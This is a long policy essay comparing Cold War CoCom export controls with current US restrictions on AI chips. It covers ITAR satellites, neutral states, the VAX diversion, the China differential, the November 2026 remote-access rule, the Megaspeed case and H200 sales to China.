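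The best-known later example is commercial satellites, which the United States began regulating as weapons again in 1999 under rules known as ITAR. From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts and so could be launched on a Chinese rocket. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) describes a similar redesign, in which French components replaced the American ones in a European star tracker, an instrument that helps a spacecraft keep its orientation.

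The laboratory found that the American share of the market had fallen on several measures.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The first column covers 1996–98 for revenue and 1994–98 for launches. People usually quote the revenue figures, often as a fall from 63 to 41 percent by 2005. The laboratory considered geostationary satellites more representative of competitiveness, and the fall there was about half as large.

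Space companies said that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17 percent of what they sold abroad. The government had rejected fewer than 1 percent of their licence applications, and the companies mostly blamed the long waits, much the same complaint as in 1987.

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) gives good reasons to doubt that the rules caused the fall in market share. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the strong American revenue of 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered during an earlier period of ITAR control. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, after most of the decline. The dot-com collapse had also bankrupted several American satellite companies.

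The American share then recovered to 69 percent in 2013, a year before the government relaxed the rules. By then Thales, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped its ITAR-free range. The most profitable model had never been free of controlled American parts, because some American suppliers had neglected to get export licences.

The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004. ITAR-free satellites might explain the increase if these figures count orders, but they cannot if the figures count launches. American firms probably did lose some contracts because of the rules, especially for satellites that customers wanted to launch from China, but the fall in their market share is poor evidence of how many.

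CEPA, a think tank, applies the satellite example to Nvidia's H200 and warns that refusing to sell technology creates foreign competitors. The comparison fits Nvidia's best chips less well, because a European manufacturer could replace an American component with a French one, but data centre operators outside China have no equally good foreign substitute for those chips. Finan's argument about advanced goods suggests that these operators will tolerate the rules for now.

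### What chip controls cost now

China provided roughly 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls of October 2022, according to analysts' estimates in RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025). Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. When the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 too in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a company filing (2025).

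Nvidia still reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. It forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Huang's $50 billion estimate of the whole Chinese AI market is about half the quarterly revenue Nvidia reported in August.

Nvidia would presumably earn more if it could sell freely to China, but how much more depends on whether it could make the extra chips. As long as other customers will buy everything it can produce, the company loses little by selling to them instead. The loss would be much larger if demand elsewhere weakened, or if Chinese competitors used their protected home market to start winning customers abroad.

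Equipment makers face a more immediate problem because they have foreign competitors. A think-tank study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) says that Chinese chipmakers are replacing American tools with tools from Chinese companies and third countries. China is the world's largest market for this equipment, so American toolmakers lose revenue that would have helped pay for research. The controls are only part of the reason for the switch. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the American controls of 2022.

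In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), Long models a more extreme case for ITIF, a think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum. If American companies stopped selling any semiconductors to China, Long estimates, they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and their research spending would fall by 24 percent. The present controls are much narrower, so these figures don't estimate their cost. The model is more useful for showing who would gain.

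| Firms from | Sales gained from American firms ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 21 |
| European Union | 15 |
| Taiwan | 14 |
| Japan | 12 |
| Mainland China | 9 |
| Other countries | 5 |

### Who would pay in a coalition

In Long's model, firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan pick up about four-fifths of what American companies lose. The pattern is similar in Finan's estimate, where four-fifths of the lost exports would have gone to Western customers, who could often buy from other Western suppliers. Finan assumed that allied firms also took the lost sales to the Soviet bloc. Under CoCom, American companies seem to have lost business mainly to their allies' companies.

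If the Netherlands and Japan matched American controls, American toolmakers would stop losing ground to Dutch and Japanese ones but would not regain their Chinese orders. One side of the debate at CSIS considers that enough, because technological leadership depends on a firm's position relative to its competitors. The Netherlands and Japan, however, would have to give up sales that their companies can still make.

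Every member would get the security benefits, but most of the cost would fall on a few companies in a few countries. The Netherlands would risk the fifth of ASML's revenue that comes from China, far more than a member without a chip equipment industry would give up, so the Dutch would probably bargain harder than most.

CoCom had no fund for compensating members or companies that lost sales. Congress threatened to withhold American aid rather than offering it as compensation for lost orders. Exceptions let some companies avoid losing a sale, but only by weakening the embargo.

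The US government compensated some of its own exporters outside CoCom. When President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, his administration took over exporters' contracts for the undelivered grain. In August 2025, by contrast, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain AI chip sales to China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

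## Neutral and non-member states

An embargo that every major supplier observes can still fail if the buyer can order through a country that has not joined. CoCom's members faced this problem first with four European neutrals, Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland, and later with East Asian countries whose electronics industries were growing. Because CoCom had no authority over any of them, the United States had to find terms on which their governments would control re-exports of American goods without openly taking its side.

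### Why the neutrals stayed out

Switzerland regarded joining an embargo against one bloc as a breach of its neutrality. It had also taken no Marshall Plan aid, so Congress had none to withdraw. But Swiss industry needed American raw materials and machinery, which the United States could withhold.

On 23 July 1951 Jean Hotz, Switzerland's senior trade official, and Harold Linder of the State Department reached an informal agreement, which their governments kept quiet. Switzerland would largely stop selling the Soviet bloc the goods on CoCom's embargo list, and would hold sales of less sensitive goods to about their usual level. In return, Swiss firms would keep their access to American supplies. The Swiss government could tell its public that it was only preventing abnormal trade. The Hotz–Linder agreement left gaps, however, and two decades later a Swiss company reportedly sold grinding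 machines to the Soviet Union.

Sweden's neutrality was a policy rather than a treaty obligation, but the government still would not join CoCom. In the early 1950s it reached its own quiet understanding with Washington and discouraged sensitive sales without announcing an embargo.

Austria had less choice about neutrality, because Soviet troops occupied the east of the country until 1955 and permanent neutrality was in effect a condition of their departure. Finland had a long border with the Soviet Union, signed a treaty with it in 1948 and traded heavily with it. Western governments pressed the Finns less hard, since too much pressure might have pushed them closer to Moscow. Finnish companies that wanted American parts still had to accept American terms on resale.

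### Tighter rules in the 1980s

A National Academies panel sent delegations to Austria and Sweden in early 1986 and reported in 1987. Its *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* describe two ways of enforcing American export controls without adopting CoCom's.

Austrians said that their neutrality depended on a stable economy, and that exports made up 35 percent of that economy. Accepting CoCom's lists was politically impossible. Instead, a law adopted at the end of 1984 applied to each shipment the controls imposed by its country of origin, including any re-export licence requirement. This kept an American computer in Vienna under American conditions without Austria endorsing an American list.

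Sweden concentrated on checking buyers. From 1982 its defence procurement agency issued end-use certificates for sensitive American computers, inspected the buyer's premises before the Americans granted a licence, and inspected them again every 12 months. The Soviet Union accused the Swedes of "catering" to Washington. Swedish companies disliked the American re-export rules but obeyed them because they needed the American market. They were also looking for ways to design their products without American parts.

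Neither Austria nor Sweden had a good way to control goods in transit. Austrian customs officers were uneasy about seizing cargo in bonded zones, where goods wait without formally entering the country. They could act if a shipment was mislabelled, but they had too few staff to find one without a tip-off. Sweden had few laws that applied to goods in transit.

### The VAX shipment of 1983

The best-known diversion of the period exposed this weakness. Richard Müller, a West German businessman who had sold American technology to the East before, used a company he controlled in South Africa to order a VAX 11/782 and related equipment. The VAX was a powerful computer made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. The Commerce Department licensed the export to Müller's South African company.

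The computer went to South Africa. Müller's associates then packed it into containers and put them on a Swedish ship bound for Sweden via Hamburg. From Sweden, the computer was to continue to the Soviet Union. In November 1983 West German customs officers, alerted by the Americans, seized part of the cargo in Hamburg. Swedish customs seized more after the ship reached Sweden.

The licence application gave the correct first destination but a false final one. Sweden's new certificates did not help, presumably because nobody had requested one, since Sweden was not named as the destination. West Germany belonged to CoCom, but its law also limited what officials could do with goods in transit. The panel found that in such cases the United States could often only ask the host government to delay a shipment while somebody looked for a legal reason to stop it.

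Good intelligence and willing customs officers stopped these containers. The case suggests that cooperation with a neutral state can work, but also that export controls can't rely on certificates, which would not have stopped the shipment. The seized equipment cannot have helped Soviet weapons design, so any benefit of the kind Galeev and Sastry describe must have come from earlier shipments that got through.

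The publicity changed attitudes in Sweden. The panel found that most of the trouble there came from "techno-bandits", who set up companies in Sweden purely to send Western technology on to the Warsaw Pact, and that the large Swedish manufacturers were seldom involved. By 1986 the government had announced further rules against the techno-bandits.

### Asian suppliers and the bargain on offer

By then, officials across Western Europe were telling the panel that the neutrals were a smaller problem than South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. These four countries could resell Western goods and, increasingly, make their own versions. The officials wanted a common approach to them and doubted that American re-export controls would solve the problem.

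CoCom already had a "third country initiative" to persuade countries outside the committee to stop re-exports of controlled goods. The United States added an incentive in 1985, when it amended its export control law to direct the Commerce Department to treat a non-member country like a CoCom member if its controls were comparable in practice.

Under the bargain with the United States, a foreign government would issue import certificates, confirm that goods had arrived, license their re-export and check suspicious cargo in transit. In return, its companies would need fewer American licences and get the rest sooner, which was valuable because American licensing was so slow. Singapore introduced import certificates in the 1980s, and South Korea signed a memorandum with the United States in 1987. By the mid-1990s, American regulations listed Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand,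 South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland as cooperating countries, but not Singapore.

A government that kept its commitments could still lose business to one that did not. In 1990 British officials told a second National Academies panel that the initiative was better than no effort, but that other CoCom members were letting controlled technology be re-exported. The panel's *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* also record British doubts about inspecting Western equipment in Eastern Europe. The inspections would have to continue for as long as the equipment lasted, which the British thought too expensive, and they would extend American authority further into other countries. The same problem is worse for data centres, because an operator can change customers without moving any chips.

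### The November 2026 rule

The main American rule on AI chips in third countries, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, and its targets include Singapore and Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

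Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent access to one abroad. The rule addresses this with one licence requirement based on who uses a data centre and another based on where the chips are going.

| | Licences based on the customer | Licences based on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Where they apply | Data centres in any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
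| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips, knowing that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo | Sending advanced chips to these countries or transferring them within one |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the required reports are filed |

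A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Suppliers must investigate who owns their customers. Officials will judge applications for the first type of licence case by case.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips, a small number for a company training leading AI models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

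The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Johor starts with Malaysian customers and later rents enough capacity to a Chinese company, its owner or operator will then need a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

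American cloud companies can bring chips into the five countries without the second type of licence, but an American data centre in Malaysia would still need the first type to serve Alibaba above the limit. The exemption explicitly favours American companies over their Malaysian and Singaporean competitors, whereas European firms could only suspect such favouritism under CoCom.

The bureau also threatened governments, saying it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system for countries that "tolerate evasion". Individual companies could lose access to American goods. Washington had also backed the Cold War agreements with threats, but had usually made them in private.

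### Megaspeed

The rule appeared within days of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to explain how such a new company could buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba and raised billions of dollars. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because it was nominally Singaporean.

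Müller needed a licence for his VAX and got it by misdescribing the buyer, whereas Megaspeed needed no licence, so no official had to check who owned it before the chips left. Investigators now have to establish whether it was really a Chinese company, and whether its chips went to China or stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use. Sending them to China would be a familiar kind of smuggling. Whether the Southeast Asian arrangement would be legal depends partly on who really owned Megaspeed and partly on the older rules, whose meaning Morrison Foerster says is in dispute.

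The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

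Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. McGuire names one possible supplier, Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US trade restrictions. American rules do not stop Chinese-owned firms in the United States from buying AI chips. If Aivres was the source, the weak point was in American law, and better policing in Singapore would have solved only part of the problem. The new country licences should help, because suppliers now need permission to send the chips to Singapore.

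On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive goods under American export controls without a licence. The additions included Megaspeed affiliates in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the department as citing a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has said press reports about it lack verifiable evidence, and no criminal charges against it had been reported by late November.

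The listing came 17 months after the joint inspection. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau, and that a listing then stalled for months. The two departments said they issued their statement partly to correct inaccurate reporting, and it does not mention a pause. Either way, a lack of foreign cooperation does not explain the delay, because Singapore had helped with the inspection long before Washington threatened it.

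### What third countries want

Singapore wants to keep buying US AI chips. The day after the bureau released the rule, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, had asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments then agreed to work on arrangements for continued access (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). By 1 December, Jacob Helberg, an American official, had praised Singapore's cooperation and suggested that the country could shape a standard for trusted data centres (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*,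 2026).

This is close to the bargain of the 1980s, with inspections of data centres in place of import certificates. The United States had tried a version of it in October 2024, when it began offering faster access to chips for data centres it had approved in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to disclose their customers and security measures, and that the host government would have to give assurances about the technology's safety.

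Malaysia has more to lose from a general loss of confidence. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The day after the Entity List additions, its government said it would advise every data centre operator not to host or serve the seven companies. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, also reports that the United States had listed one Megaspeed affiliate under Malaysia, but Malaysian officials replied that it was an Indonesian subsidiary and was not active in Malaysia's data centres. Local governments can correct such mistakes if Washington consults them.

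Thailand also hopes to become a regional hub. In February 2026 it had 42 data centres, with about 750 billion baht invested in them, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026). The most useful American concession to all three governments would therefore probably be a dependable supply of chips for operators that pass inspection.

### Inducement or compulsion

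These quick responses are evidence that threats get attention. Within two days of the rule's release, Malaysia told its data centres to comply, and it had an advisory ready a day after the listings. But announcements are easy to make, and advice to operators is weaker than a law that punishes them for violations. Austria and Sweden took longer but developed working procedures, including annual visits to the machines.

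Compulsion has one clear advantage in a case like Megaspeed's, which is that a licence requirement lets American officials ask about ownership before a sale, whether or not the host government is diligent. It is weaker after delivery, because American agents cannot enter a data centre in Johor on their own authority and need local company records, customs files and police to find out who is using it. A government that expects only penalties has a reason to report as little as possible. The Reagan administration had a similar fear when Congress wanted to punish Toshiba and Kongsberg.

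Inducements can also fail, because they reward a government for having a control system, and a country can issue flawless certificates while its traders ignore them. The better Cold War agreements combined inducements with threats. Switzerland knew in 1951 that it could lose American supplies, but it also knew what it had to do to keep them. The summary of the 2026 rule lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion but no comparable benefits for countries that prevent it. Singapore's talks may produce such benefits. If they do, the threat will have usefully started a bargain. If they don't, Singapore's companies will have a growing reason to look for chips that Washington does not control, as Swedish firms did with components.

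### How to tell whether diversion has fallen

The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. As with the Cold War cases, a rise in that number might only mean that officials were looking harder. Lower chip exports to the five countries would also be ambiguous if exports to their neighbours rose at the same time.

McGuire argues that investigators need to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish exactly how many chips went to each data centre, which would give a starting figure. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of sites every year, compare serial numbers with sales records and report the share of chips they could not find. If that share fell while the inspections stayed equally thorough, smuggling would very likely have fallen too. The price of restricted chips in China would provide a second check.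 If the gap between Chinese prices and prices elsewhere grew while demand held steady, that would suggest fewer chips were getting through.

Counting chips would miss rented computing power. To find it, inspectors would need contracts, payment records and the names of the customers' ultimate owners. They should also look for groups of supposedly separate data centres that each rent slightly less than the limit to Chinese companies. The 17 February 2027 deadline will provide some early evidence. If few operators have applied for licences by then and few have ended their contracts with Chinese customers, either such arrangements were rarer than Washington believed or most are still hidden.

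## How the allies loosened controls on China

American officials are pressing Singapore and Malaysia to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, although the United States has itself licensed some of those chips for sale to China. CoCom's members also changed their policy on China over time. They controlled trade with it more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union until 1957, equally until 1985, and more loosely after that. A difference in either direction was called a "China differential". Britain abandoned the first one, and the United States, which led CoCom, led the move to the second.

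### The wartime embargo and Britain's break with it

The United States banned all exports to China in December 1950, soon after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. In 1952 it led its allies in setting up ChinCom, a committee alongside CoCom. ChinCom's restrictions were stricter than those on the Soviet Union, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2023). ChinCom members embargoed about 200 items for China but not for the Soviet bloc.

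The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but the extra controls on China lasted almost four more years. They were hard to defend by then, because the Soviet Union could buy the same goods and send them on to China, though this took longer and added freight charges. Britain wanted more trade for Hong Kong and its own manufacturers, and Japan wanted to return to a market that had been very important to it before the Second World War. Britain first used exceptions more freely. When talks on a compromise failed, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament on 30 May 1957 that Britain would apply the same export controls to China as to the Soviet bloc.

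Most of the other members soon did the same, and CoCom absorbed ChinCom's work. The US government said it was disappointed but did not punish Britain. It kept its own embargo until 1971, so for 14 years American companies could not sell China ordinary goods that British and Japanese companies could. The allies loosened their controls because the Korean War had ended, although relations between the United States and China had hardly improved by 1957.

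### From equal treatment to special treatment

President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and the United States and China established diplomatic relations in January 1979. By then, Western governments were seeking closer ties with China, one of the two main targets of their embargo. Britain proposed selling China Harrier jets, which it described as defensive, but China never bought them. French officials interviewed for *Multilateral Export Control Policy* thought the difference between defensive and offensive aircraft had no practical importance.

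West German officials warned in the same interviews that CoCom "may well disintegrate" if its members created a new differential in China's favour. They thought the committee could work only if it treated all communist countries equally. If China got special terms, Romania might get them next, and technology sold to Romania could end up in the Soviet Union. The French said that special treatment would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was supposed to protect. They also had less to gain, since the Soviet Union was a more important market for France than China.

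The United States went ahead in stages, most of which the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) describes.

| Year | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | United States | Took China out of the licensing group it had shared with the Soviet bloc |
| 1981 | United States | Began to favour sales at up to twice the technical level allowed for the Soviet Union, and to consider arms sales |
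| 1983 | United States | Moved China into a licensing group with Britain, France and India, and set up a "green zone" of goods in seven categories for quick approval |
| Late 1985 | CoCom | Let members license certain goods in 27 categories without the committee's full review |

The 1983 move was partly symbolic, because China was the only country in its new group whose purchases CoCom still reviewed. The 1981 rule was vague, and exporters could not be sure what "twice" meant for a given machine. The 1985 agreement was more practical. It set performance limits within each category, together known as the "China Green Line". A member could license a computer below the limit and only notify CoCom, while applications for more powerful ones still went to Paris for review. The Green Line later grew to cover 30 categories.

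The National Academies say that the United States initiated the 1985 change and CoCom accepted it, but this account omits some of the pressure on CoCom. Looser American controls had produced so many applications that China cases were overwhelming the committee, and the new rules relieved it of most of them. The United States submitted 237 in January 1986 and only 64 that August.

Exporters in other member countries complained that Washington had loosened its own policy before CoCom agreed, which gave American firms a head start. The United States had still submitted its China sales to the committee. Other governments sometimes wanted looser controls than the Americans did, for instance on telephone switching and seismic equipment. In 1986 Washington reportedly agreed to a British sale of advanced telecommunications equipment that it would not let American firms export.

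### What the licences show

American approvals of controlled exports to China rose from $374 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, and applications rose from 4,300 in 1983 to 10,200 in 1985. Computers made up most of the approved value.

| Value of approved licences ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1,164 | 3,897 | 2,694 |
| Civilian aircraft and helicopters | 164 | 1,025 | 117 |
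| Equipment for making chips and other electronic devices | 23 | 95 | 74 |
| All controlled goods | 2,004 | 5,493 | 3,366 |

Actual trade was much smaller than these figures. All American exports to China in 1985, including farm products, came to only $3.9 billion. Several companies might obtain licences for the same sale, and many sales fell through. Exporters who used and returned their licences in 1986 had permission to ship $761 million of goods but shipped $483 million. Total American exports to China were lower that year than in 1980, because farm sales had fallen by more than machinery sales had risen.

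How officials handled applications is better evidence of a change. In January 1985 they approved 70 percent of the China cases they closed and sent 29 percent back without a decision. By December 1986 they were approving 89 percent and sending back 9 percent. They formally refused about 1 percent or less in both months, so exporters gained mainly because fewer applications came back undecided. The average wait fell from 83 days in January 1985 to 57 in April 1987. But cases that needed review outside the Commerce Department still took almost six months, while other CoCom governments could usually decide within a few weeks, even on sophisticated goods.

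### A counterweight to Moscow

The main strategic reason for selling China more technology was to counter the Soviet Union, which kept large forces on the Chinese border. American officials expected a stronger China to worry Moscow more than Washington, and the United States and China were reportedly cooperating on intelligence. American officials also hoped that access to Western technology would strengthen the Chinese leaders who favoured economic reform.

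Critics replied that China had an unpredictable political system and might become an adversary, or a much larger industrial competitor than Japan. The Office of Technology Assessment took these worries seriously but considered the direct military risk moderate at worst. It thought China would be too weak to pose a serious threat for several decades. Britain had already transferred the technology for its Spey jet engine, but the Chinese factory had never manufactured it successfully.

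That forecast was reasonable, but it covered a shorter period than the policy's effects would last. An engineer who learns to run a modern production line in 1985 can still be training others when relations turn hostile. The agency also thought the existing controls could adapt if China became hostile again, but warned that members would find it awkward to restore CoCom's review once they had ended it.

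China got much useful civilian technology. IBM sold it 20 to 25 mainframe computers a year from 1980. The American company Foxboro set up a joint venture in Shanghai to make industrial control systems. Before the 1983 changes, American officials held up licences until Foxboro showed that the computer inside its equipment could only control industrial processes. The changes made it easier to bring in digital technology.

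The United States also sold China some military equipment. China bought 24 civilian versions of the Black Hawk helicopter for its armed forces in 1984, and later about $22 million of technology for making artillery shells. In 1986 the US government approved the sale of electronics for 55 Chinese F-8 fighters, and the US Air Force then signed a $501 million contract for the work. These sales were much smaller than American arms sales to South Korea or Taiwan.

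American officials were least willing to help China with nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering, air superiority and the projection of military power abroad. They judged goods above the green zone case by case rather than banning them outright, and Commerce and Defense could not agree on whether an unofficial "red zone" existed. American firms were often able to sell China spectrum analysers, which can help identify a submarine from its noise, because officials could justify them as civilian instruments and China would have struggled to copy them. Supercomputers were much more sensitive because they were used to design nuclear weapons.

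### The halt after Tiananmen

After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989, President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales, military exchanges and export licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The fighter programme stopped, and China cancelled it the following year. Congress restricted licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets, and in February 1990 it also told the president to negotiate with CoCom's other members to suspend any further loosening of controls on China.

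The halt did not restore the old controls. In 1991 the National Academies still described a China Green Line, which set easier limits for China than for other targets. Because CoCom decisions required unanimity, blocking a new concession was much easier than withdrawing the one made in 1985.

The West Germans had been partly right in 1979 that one differential would be followed by others. In June 1990 CoCom agreed to limited special treatment for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But the collapse of communist rule in all three countries explains this better than the Chinese precedent does. Nor did unequal treatment break up CoCom, which lasted more than eight years after it gave China easier terms.

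### The H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for that market. In July it said it would grant the licences, and by August it was issuing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which many American manufacturers need. He also played down the H20, saying it was far from Nvidia's best chip. Both explanations could be true, but a chip that hardly mattered would not have been worth much in a trade. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

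The H200 was a larger concession because it is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, by the measure of processing performance in American export rules. Trump announced after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the United States charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

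For months the approvals led to very little trade. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American export control bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Yet Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

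By then Beijing was restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

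Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of these sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. At roughly $25,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 chips, far fewer than the number said to be in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had no plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December 2026, the American policy of reviewing H200 sales case by case appeared to remain in force, and Congress was considering a ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese import policy may now be limiting H200 sales more than American export policy is.

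### When the leader changes course

In the 1980s and again with AI chips, the United States loosened controls first, offered China less than its best technology, and approved far more exports than China received. But in the 1980s the other CoCom members soon got the same freedom to sell, and they shared the strategic aim, since a China that tied down Soviet divisions in Asia helped West Germany too. Today China is the rival, so selling it H200 chips does not strengthen anyone against a common enemy.

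In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment considered whether the United States could use technology as a bargaining chip with China, and thought it might work in a few cases negotiated privately. While seeking a nuclear cooperation agreement, for example, China had joined the International Atomic Energy Agency and promised not to help other countries build nuclear weapons. The office doubted that threats to withhold technology would achieve much, because China could usually buy from someone else. The United States has a stronger position in AI chips, since no foreign company sells a close equivalent of Nvidia's best. But China can now withhold rare earths, which makes it a much stronger negotiator than it was in 1985.

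American bargaining with Beijing puts allies in an awkward position when Washington wants them to tighten their own controls. The Dutch government could reasonably ask why ASML should stop servicing machines in China while Nvidia may sell chips there. The best American answer is that an H200 gives China one more chip, whereas a lithography machine can help make chips for years. A coalition could sensibly allow the first and forbid the second. The Dutch would be easier to persuade if Washington had agreed on this distinction with them beforehand, instead of changing its chip policy in talks with Beijing.

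CoCom's reviews gave its members some protection against such surprises, even from the United States. A new coalition could require members to give notice before easing a shared control, and release the others from the control if one member eased it anyway. Washington would probably dislike the second rule, because easing a control as a concession to Beijing would also free the allies from it. For the same reason, allies could be more confident that Washington would not later trade away a control they had accepted at its request.

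## From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement and separate national controls

An AI coalition that required its members to give notice before easing a control would need a forum for those notices. The United States and its allies closed CoCom in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and has no power over its members' sales. Governments that want to keep chipmaking equipment from China have therefore acted under their own laws. How much they have managed to agree on this way is the best evidence of whether they could create a CoCom for AI now.

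### How CoCom ended

On 1 May 1990, about six months after the Berlin Wall opened, the United States proposed cutting CoCom's lists and replacing the industrial one with a short "core list". A National Academies delegation was in Europe that week, and its *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* describe governments that still wanted controls on very advanced technology but no longer believed the Warsaw Pact would invade. Many Europeans, especially the Germans, now saw the East as a market.

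British officials wanted to build the new list from scratch and limit it to 12 categories. For each technology, they would ask whether it was still changing, whether governments could control it, and whether other countries sold it freely. A French official said CoCom needed a complete overhaul to survive, but could not see how it would change while one member could block the other 16. Yet both governments wanted to keep the unanimity rule. The British thought only consensus would hold every country's exporters to the same terms.

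In June 1990 CoCom members dropped about a quarter of the industrial categories they controlled. CoCom's core list took effect in September 1991 with nine broad categories, including electronics, computers and advanced materials.

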